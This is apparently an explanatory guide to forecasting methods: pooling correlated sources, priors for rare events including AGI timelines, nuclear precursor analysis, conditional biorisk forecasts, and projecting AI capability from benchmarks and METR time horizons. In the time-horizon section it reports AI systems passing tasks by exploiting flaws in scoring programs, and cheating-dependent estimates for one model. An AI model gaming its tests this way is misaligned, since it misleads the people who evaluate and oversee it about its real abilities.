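The numbers settle at stable values, but the model's own data now have a weight of 82% in its forecast instead of the intended 70%, so any error in those data affects the forecast more. The gap between the model and the market also shrinks from 14 points to eight, although no new information about the race has been added. Someone who treated the model and the market as independent would be too confident in the result.

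Market prices can be useful because traders may know things that a model cannot include, such as private polls, a candidate's illness or a scandal that broke an hour ago. Excluding prices would discard that information along with the circular part. Expert ratings supply some of the same information, but they change less often than prices.

Modellers can test how much a market adds by checking whether the gap between its price and the forecast of a model without market data helped predict the results of past races. If it did, the price deserves some weight. FiftyPlusOne argues that anyone who includes market data should at least let readers see a version without them, which would also make this test possible.

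The same problem arises with AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they describe as independent methods. But traders can read the surveys and the models, survey respondents can read the market forecasts, and both groups see the same new AI systems. Agreement between the three methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no information.

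## Where does a probability come from when the event is rare or has never happened?

Experts need a starting point for their probabilities before anyone can pool them. An event that has never happened has a frequency of zero in the record, but no evidence could ever raise a forecast of exactly zero. Forecasters can instead assume a starting distribution and update it on the years without the event, borrow a rate from similar events, break the event into steps that do happen, or relate its probability to an indicator they can observe.

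### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and assumed that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). After *s* successes in *n* trials,

P(success on the next trial) = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

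To see why, mark a random point on a line from 0 to 1, at position *p*. Each trial drops another random point on the line and counts as a success if it lands to the left of the mark, which happens with probability *p*. After *n* trials there are *n* + 1 points, including the mark, and *n* + 2 gaps between and around them. Because all the points are drawn in the same way, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If *s* points lie to the left of the mark, so do *s* + 1 gaps, and the next trial succeeds with probability (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

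For an event that has never happened, *s* is zero and the chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success. The rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, that AGI arrives in the following 16 years.

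The length of a trial is arbitrary, and the next table shows how much it matters.

| Length of a trial | Chance in the first year of research | Chance in the first ten years | Chance by 2036, after 64 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 50% | 91% | 20% |
| Month | 92% | 99% | 20% |
| Day | 99.7% | 99.97% | 20% |

The rule starts with even odds on the first trial, however short the trial is. After a long record, the length chosen for a trial hardly affects the forecast. The forecast is still too high, though, because few people would give an ambitious research project a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year.

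The same fault affects the common argument that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In Davidson's example, a building has stood for a month, and Laplace's rule gives roughly even odds that someone will knock it down within another month. Anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to stand for decades.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the even odds on the first trial with a probability taken from comparable projects. In the simplest version of his framework,

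P(event in the next *m* years) = *m*/(*M* + *n* + *m*)

where *n* is the number of years without success and *M* is the number of years within which success had an even chance when the work began. The chance in the first year is 1/(*M* + 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *M* is one trial, whether that is a year or a day. If a forecaster chooses *M* in years and then switches to months, all three quantities are multiplied by 12 and the answer stays the same.

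Choosing *M* is the hard part. Davidson used four reference classes, each of which suggests a value or a limit for the chance of success in the first year.

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
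| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The third class works as a check, because if a forecaster gave every ambitious technology a high chance of success each year, the expected number of breakthroughs per decade would be implausibly large. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least, the usual trade-off in choosing a reference class.

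Davidson weighed these figures by judgement because he found no useful formula for combining them. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. That value gives a 25% chance of success within 100 years of starting and a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, which is one-fifth of the chance Laplace's rule gives for that date.

The start date matters less than one might expect. For example, one could count only from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable.

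| Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |

If success was always unlikely in any given year, decades without it are unsurprising and barely change the estimate. A start date of 5000 BC would lower the forecast to about 0.2%, but only if a Bronze Age year counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the forecast was then about 3%.

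The choice of unit for measuring effort has a larger effect. One of Davidson's alternatives defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. He assumed that the central value of 1/300 suits a field whose total research grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in US research effort since 1930. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The 16 years to 2036 then count as 40 typical years and the previous 64 as 160, which gives a probability of 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

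Davidson's other alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, so the result depends on future spending. He estimated a probability of 11% if the most expensive system in 2036 cost $100 million to train and 20% if it cost $100 billion, and he took 15% as the central figure.

A forecaster combines different versions by giving each one a starting weight, then multiplying that weight by the probability, under that version, of what has happened since. The next table shows this calculation for three first-year probabilities with equal starting weights.

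| Chance in the first year | Starting weight | Probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The combined forecast is 5.4% with the updated weights, compared with 9.5% with equal weights. It is lower because the long wait was very unlikely under the most optimistic version, so that version lost weight.

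Davidson's final estimate starts with a 30% weight on each of the three units and 10% on the possibility that AGI can never be built. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or between 1% and 18% with other inputs he found plausible. The 1% figure comes mainly from assuming at the outset that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. The years without AGI so far do little to justify a figure that low.

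A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the framework, calls the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could tell us about later ones. Davidson replies that the trials needn't be real, because they are a way to generate a distribution for the total effort AGI will require. He also argues that the choice of inputs affects the result much more than the type of distribution does. This defends the mathematics but doesn't answer the reader's other complaint, since the inputs still come from judgements about loosely similar projects.

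AGI in Davidson's sense did not arrive by the end of 2025. He had calculated in advance that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if that happened. Most of the drop occurs because 11 years remain instead of 16. In the version with calendar years and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, five more years without AGI lower the annual chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369.

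The AI Impacts surveys showed expert opinion moving the other way. Davidson's framework can't reflect the progress behind that shift, because its only evidence about AI is the amount of effort and the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. He intended the 4.6% as a prior, to be updated on evidence such as trends in what AI systems can do. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as competing with forecasts that already use that evidence.

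### Borrowing from similar events

Davidson's framework also has a setting called the number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly the estimate changes with new evidence. It measures how similar the forecaster thinks the event is to others in its reference class. Hierarchical models use the same idea to pool the records of related events, so each event's estimate draws on the others' histories as well as its own.

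Suppose a new type of chemical plant has operated for 50 years without a serious accident, while related types average one accident per 100 years of operation. The estimate for the new type is

annual chance = (*v* + accidents)/(100*v* + years of operation)

where *v* is the number of virtual accidents. A large *v* means that all types of plant have similar accident rates, and a small *v* means that the rates vary widely. The table uses values of 10, 1 and 0.1.

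| Standard deviation of accident rates across plant types | Weight on the new type's own record | Annual chance after no accidents | Annual chance after one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the average rate | 5% | 0.95% | 1.05% |
| Equal to the average rate | 33% | 0.67% | 1.33% |
| Three times the average rate | 83% | 0.17% | 1.83% |

The estimate after 50 safe years varies almost sixfold across the rows, even though every row uses the same data. One accident at the new type raises the estimate elevenfold if the plant types differ greatly, but changes it little if they are very similar.

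FiftyPlusOne applies the same shrinkage to polling firms' house effects. It can estimate how much firms differ because dozens of them publish polls. A safety analyst with records from 40 types of plant could likewise estimate how much the types differ. With only three or four types, the analyst can learn very little about that spread, much as forecasters can learn little about extreme polling errors from ten elections. The analyst should then show the forecast under several assumptions about the spread.

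Pooling also requires that the analyst has no reason to expect the new type to be safer or more dangerous than the rest. If it runs at much higher pressure, for example, the model should include pressure as a predictor.

Davidson advises using more virtual successes when an event closely matches one reference class whose members resemble each other. AGI is only loosely linked to several classes, so he prefers between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters most when the first-year probability is high. If that probability is 1/100, moving from 0.1 to 10 virtual successes raises his forecast for 2036 from 2% to 14%. If it is 1/1,000, the same change raises the forecast only from 0.9% to 1.6%.

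### Learning from near misses

Some rare events have nearly happened many times. Severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core is an example. The only such accident at a US power plant since 1969 was at Three Mile Island in 1979, and one accident is far too few to estimate a rate. But failures that could contribute to such an accident, such as a broken pump or a loss of outside power, happen fairly often.

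The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to use this evidence. A precursor is an event that could have led to severe core damage if other things had also gone wrong. NRC staff look for precursors in inspection reports and in the event reports that plant operators file. Of the 165 event reports in 2024, staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025).

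For each candidate event, analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They map the failures that occurred onto those sequences (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1999), setting the probability of those failures to 1 and leaving the remaining safeguards at their usual probabilities of failing. They then calculate the conditional probability of core damage given the failures that occurred, and the event counts as a precursor if this is at least one in a million.

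The following invented example starts when a plant loses outside power. The core is damaged only if all four steps occur.

| Step | Probability if the steps are independent | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The first emergency generator fails | 5% | 5% |
| The second emergency generator fails | 5% | 30% |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 10% | 10% |
| Staff can't restore power in time | 20% | 60% |
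| **Core damage** | **1 in 20,000** | **about 1 in 1,100** |

In the second column, the analyst used each safeguard's overall failure rate. But if the first generator has failed, the cause may be bad fuel or a maintenance mistake that also affects the second generator. The storm that cut the power may also have blocked the roads. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is calculated assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. Ignoring this here makes core damage look 18 times less likely than it is.

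Now suppose the plant loses outside power and the first generator fails, but the second works and nothing is damaged. The first step is now certain, so the conditional probability of core damage is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 1.8%, which is 18,000 times the threshold for a precursor.

The programme also covers faults that staff discover before the equipment is needed. For these, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while the equipment was out of service. If the first generator was broken for a month, and the plant has a 0.25% chance of losing outside power in a month, the increase is 0.0025 × (0.018 − 0.0009), or about 43 in a million. That is enough for the fault to count as a precursor, even if outside power was never lost.

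Most reported events are far less serious than these. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. Only 262 exceeded one in a million, and three exceeded one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. One event at one in ten represents as much risk as 100,000 events at one in a million, so any estimate of the total risk depends heavily on how analysts model a few serious cases. The estimate also leaves out any accident sequence that nobody has thought of.

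Precursor analysis therefore needs reliable reporting of near misses and a good model of how they could become disasters. In a field that lacks either, forecasters can still break an event into steps, but they have to estimate the probabilities by judgement and can more easily overlook dependence between the steps.

Steps can also depend on each other because the forecaster is unsure how hard the whole task is. Suppose a technology needs four breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of happening by some date. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 6%. But suppose the forecaster thinks the field is equally likely to be tractable, with a 90% chance of each breakthrough, or intractable, with a 10% chance of each. Each breakthrough still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is 33%. After three successes, the chance of the fourth is 90%, because the successes are evidence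 that the field is tractable.

Davidson tested a version of his framework in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He called the independence assumption "fairly unrealistic", since it prevents success on one achievement from raising the forecast for another. Requiring more achievements slightly raised his forecast for 2036, from 4.2% with one to 5.4% with two. He had kept the chance of success in the first 100 years about the same, so the extra requirement made early success less likely and later success more likely. He also made no assumption about how many of the achievements were already complete.

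### Tying a rare event to an indicator

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a rare event if something easier to observe happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that used this approach. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

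| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The baseline has to be an average of the risks with and without the indicator, weighted by how likely the indicator is:

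baseline = P(indicator) × risk with it + P(no indicator) × risk without it

If a single forecaster gives a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5%, the probability they assign to reaching the indicator in time can't exceed 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If it were higher, the first term alone would exceed the baseline. A panel's medians don't have to satisfy this equation, but these fit it reasonably well, because most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

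They were wrong by at least five years. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared AI with five teams of virologists on the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the study's indicators, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the conditional forecast implies that the experts' estimate of the risk should have risen fivefold, to 1.5%. But AI passing the test early could mean either that it became dangerous sooner than they expected or that the test is easier than they thought, and so a weaker sign of danger. When they answered, the experts may also have imagined that AI would have advanced in many other ways by the time it passed the test.

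A later FRI survey suggests that forecasters did not simply adopt the higher number. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, so the survey doesn't directly test whether the original experts would have followed their own conditional forecasts.

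The new survey used an indicator closer to the feared event. In a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet and mid-2025 LLMs, and the rest only the internet.

| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
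| Internet and LLMs | 27% | 5.2% |

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups. It therefore gave no clear sign that AI systems helped novices do the work, even though a similar system could match expert virologists on a written test. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

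Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would conclude if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They have therefore stated in advance how much that result should change their estimate, but no outcome has yet shown whether a fivefold increase in novices' success doubles the risk of an outbreak.

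## How are AI test results combined to project when a capability level will be reached?

Weak AI systems all score near zero on a hard test and strong systems all score near 100% on an easy one, so neither result shows how far apart the systems are. AI has improved so fast that most benchmarks stop distinguishing the best systems within a few years. To project further ahead, forecasters need a scale that covers a wider range of ability. They can build one by joining many tests, or by ordering tasks according to how long they take people.

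### Joining tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks with a model that gives each AI system one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty:

score = *σ*(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a low slope, because scores on it rise slowly as capability grows. Capability is a latent variable, like daily support for the Coalition in Jackman's model of Australian polls.

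Systems that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare systems that didn't take the same ones. In this invented example, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| System | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| A | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| B | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 4 |

On the easy test, a system's capability is the log-odds of its score, which gives 0 for Old, 2 for A and 3 for B. On the hard test, A and B have log-odds of −2 and −1. These differ by 1, as do the capabilities of A and B, so the hard test also has a slope of 1. A's result puts the hard test's difficulty at 4, because 2 − 4 = −2. New scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4, although New and Old took no test in common.

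The link depends entirely on A and B. If B had scored 50% on the hard test, the slope would be 2 and the difficulty 3, and New's capability would fall from 4 to 3 even though its own score stayed the same. A and B also scored near the top of the easy test, where small errors matter most. An error of one percentage point changes the implied capability by about 0.2 at a score of 95%, but by only 0.04 at 50%.

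Ho and colleagues had much more overlap than this. They used 1,324 scores from 179 systems, covering about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs, and kept only systems with scores on at least four benchmarks. They fitted the model by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that shrinks the estimates. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is still hard to estimate because nearly every system scores close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think the model probably overestimates it, so a forecaster who used one of these benchmarks as a threshold might project too late a date.

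The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same model in its Epoch Capabilities Index, but fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch refits the whole model when it adds systems or benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points, so a forecaster should take all the values in a trend from the same edition of the index.

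Even the distances between systems depend on the choice of scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that any transformation of a latent scale that keeps systems in the same order can fit the answers equally well, provided that the curve relating capability to scores changes to match. For example, replacing every capability value with its exponential would leave the predicted scores unchanged but turn a straight trend into a steepening one. Extending a straight line therefore assumes that progress will stay steady on the particular scale chosen.

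The evidence for the order of the systems is stronger. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar model to a separate collection of test results and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's ranking across 74 systems.

### Is one number enough?

The model assumes that one number describes a system's ability on every test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, checked this with 96 configurations of AI systems, all scored on the same 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The three factors had no advantage with tree-based prediction methods, but those methods were less accurate overall.

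Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer systems are better at almost everything. Two tests will therefore correlate across systems of different ages even if they measure unrelated skills. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Removing the time trend from every benchmark cut that factor's share of the common variation from 75% to 60%, though with so few configurations the drop could be due to chance. If developers start to concentrate on particular skills, scores that used to rise together may stop doing so.

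A test can measure a second ability that is real but too small to matter. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) divided a large multiple-choice exam into scientific and other subjects. Ability in the two groups had a correlation of about 0.97, yet a statistical model with two abilities predicted hidden answers better than a model with one. The log score improved by about 0.0003 per answer, averaged over roughly 700,000 hidden answers.

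Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than their general capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on a test that uses images. Because developers specialise in this way, a Claude model might cross a coding threshold before the general index suggests that any system should.

Progress can also look more uneven than it is. Recent systems seem to have gained most on harder tasks, but *CurveShift* (2026) found that a single rising ability would produce most of this pattern, because a system that has solved nearly all the easy tasks has little room to improve except on the hard ones. This effect did not explain all of the extra gains on harder tasks.

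Even if a single ability describes AI systems fairly well, estimates of it can be unreliable. Such models, known as item response theory, come from school testing, where thousands of pupils answer a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and only a few dozen systems. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank systems unreliably when there were few systems or their abilities were clustered. Ho and colleagues fit their model to average scores instead of individual answers, which leaves far fewer quantities to estimate, but their systems are also clustered, with the ten best within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress.

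### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software. For each task, METR times several engineers and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This leaves out people who failed, some of whom would have needed longer. For the 29% of tasks with too few usable attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate.

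Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times without help. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, so log₂(horizon) = *a*/*b*. For example, a system might have a one-hour horizon and odds of success that halve each time the task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
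|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

This system's 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon can therefore change the projected date substantially when a threshold requires reliable performance.

For the most part, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour can dependably do about half of one-hour tasks and can't do the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when a system attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent and had the fitted chance of success, the figure would be about 60%. Running the same tasks again therefore adds much less information than running new ones.

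METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date, and the points have roughly followed a straight line. METR fits each system's curve without using its release date, so the method doesn't force this pattern. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Their capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. They estimate that scores rise by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the predicted horizon by 7.6 and so also implies a doubling time of about four months. The two scales are partly based on the same evidence, because they describe many of the same systems.

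Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take humans. They fitted curves instead of a straight line and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did, by all 12 of their accuracy measures. Using curves made the most difference for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

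They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on its tasks even where the minutes are misleading.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that May but could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for it.

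The suite has few long tasks, and the longest take people about 30 hours. Suppose it contains 20 tasks that each take about eight hours, and a system's odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the system's odds of success on those 20 tasks.

| Tasks solved out of 20 | Odds of success | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.9 | 15 hours |
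| 15 | 3 | 24 hours |
| 17 | 5.7 | 45 hours |

If a model has a 75% chance of success on each of 20 tasks, sampling error can easily raise or lower its number of successes by two. Here, that variation is enough to move the estimated horizon between 15 and 45 hours.

The estimated horizon also depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose the system solves 13 tasks honestly, passes four by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program and fails three. If METR counted the four as failures, the horizon would be 15 hours. Leaving them out would give 35 hours, and counting them as successes would give 45. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each treating cheating differently, and did not consider the results robust. Each treatment measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the system did honestly, but the system might have solved some of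 those tasks if the shortcut had not existed.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between one-week and one-month tasks, a small improvement in AI systems could multiply the horizon, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while systems keep improving.

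### When the test changes

METR has replaced its task suite once. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of four months on the old suite would therefore be about 3.3 months on the new one for the same systems. If a forecaster plotted early systems on the old suite and recent ones on the new suite, the switch alone could make progress appear to speed up.

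Seven systems are too few to determine this relationship precisely. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31. Because he used ordinary regression, noise in the old measurements tends to make the fitted slope too low.

The scale used for the scores also affects the comparison. For six systems that took both MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa's slope was about 1 with log-odds, 1.3 with raw percentages and 2 with logarithms of the scores. The gaps between systems look the same on both tests in log-odds, but a third larger on MMLU-Pro in raw percentages. Log-odds suit scores with a floor and a ceiling, but six systems are too few to show that log-odds are the correct scale. A better design would choose in advance which systems take both tests, so that they cover the whole range of scores and come from several developers.

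Costa originally set out to forecast capability from the computing power used in training. Of the 62 systems he collected records for, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| METR horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

A forecaster can't treat these gaps as random. Developers of closed systems often keep their compute secret, and none of the 2026 closed releases in the sample had a compute estimate. A model of how compute affects the horizon would therefore be based on a few older systems whose developers disclosed more or whose compute outsiders could estimate.

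Most of the measurements also came from one source. METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's records (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the collection is equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. The 52 results used the same tasks, scoring and fitting method, so they probably share errors too. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. He selected the systems partly for the analysis he wanted to run, so 73% isn't an estimate of METR's share of all AI evidence. The shortage of systems with both measurements is still an obstacle for anyone using the same public records.

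### From a trend to a date

With a straight trend, the projection is simple division:

years until the threshold = (threshold − current level)/annual rise

If the threshold is a score on one benchmark, the Rosetta Stone model converts it into a capability by dividing the log-odds of the score by the benchmark's slope, then adding the benchmark's difficulty. In the invented example above, 80% on the hard test corresponds to a capability of 4 + 1.4, or 5.4.

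Epoch put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167 on its index. Suppose a threshold lies at 180 and the best score rises by 15 points a year. The remaining 13 points would take 13/15 of a year, or about 0.9 years, so the projected date is the summer of 2027. The next table gives projections for different thresholds and rates of increase.

| Threshold | 10 points a year | 15 points a year | 20 points a year |
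|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 180 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.65 years |
| 185 | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

Moderate changes to two inputs move the date from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. At the central rate of progress, changing the threshold by five points shifts the date by four months.

The estimated rate of progress depends on which years are included. Epoch AI reports a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with six points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% in October 2024. At six points a year, the index would take more than two years to rise from 167 to 180.

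A change of speed is also hard to establish from so few leading systems. When Ho and colleagues generated artificial data with no acceleration, their detection method still found acceleration 38% of the time on average. The acceleration in the real data has better support, since it appears on both scales and coincides with a known change in how developers train systems. But a forecaster who saw a similar bend in the latest few months of data should be cautious about extrapolating it.

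Progress is also uneven over short periods. The best index score rose by six points in the three months after o1-mini's release in September 2024, then by two points in the next three and a half months. The best score rises only when a developer releases a higher-scoring system, so it can reach a threshold months before or after the trend line does.

A forecaster can calculate the probability with the same formula as for an election, using the threshold as the cut-off. Suppose the standard deviation is two points for the current level, three for the annual rise and three for the position of the threshold. After one year, the expected level is 182 and the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3² + 3²), or 4.7 points. The chance that the level has crossed the threshold, estimated at 180, is then Φ(2/4.7), or 67%.

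The last column of the table adds a 20% chance that progress slows at once to five points a year.

| Time from now | Chance if the trend continues | Chance with a possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 6% |
| 1 year | 67% | 54% |
| 18 months | 95% | 79% |
| 2 years | 99% | 86% |

A slowdown hardly affects the forecast for the next six months, but after two years it raises the chance of still being below the threshold from 1% to 14%. The 20% can't be estimated from past scores and has to come from judgement about factors such as computing power, research and regulation. A forecaster could add the possibility of faster progress in the same way, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

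### How have earlier projections done?

Ho and colleagues tested their method by projecting the trend forward using only the data available in September 2024. The projection slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every system that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model, which no one could have foreseen from the earlier scores. They chose the date because it was close to the worst case for their method, so the small error is encouraging.

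Results since the paper provide another check. The paper estimated a trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so the trend equals about 13 index points a year. Extending it from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 gives 164 by September 2026, or between about 162 and 167 using the interval. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is at the top of that range. This is only one outcome about a year ahead, so it can't test the paper's projection for October 2028, which corresponds to roughly 192 on the index.

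Projecting the score on a particular benchmark is harder, because it depends on that test's curve as well as on the general trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six methods. Some predicted the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main factor shared by several benchmarks or a rating based on users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The paper fitted each method to older systems and tested it on newer ones, using 38 systems and six benchmarks. The table gives typical errors for the leading systems, in percentage points.

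| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through chatbot ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the shared factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

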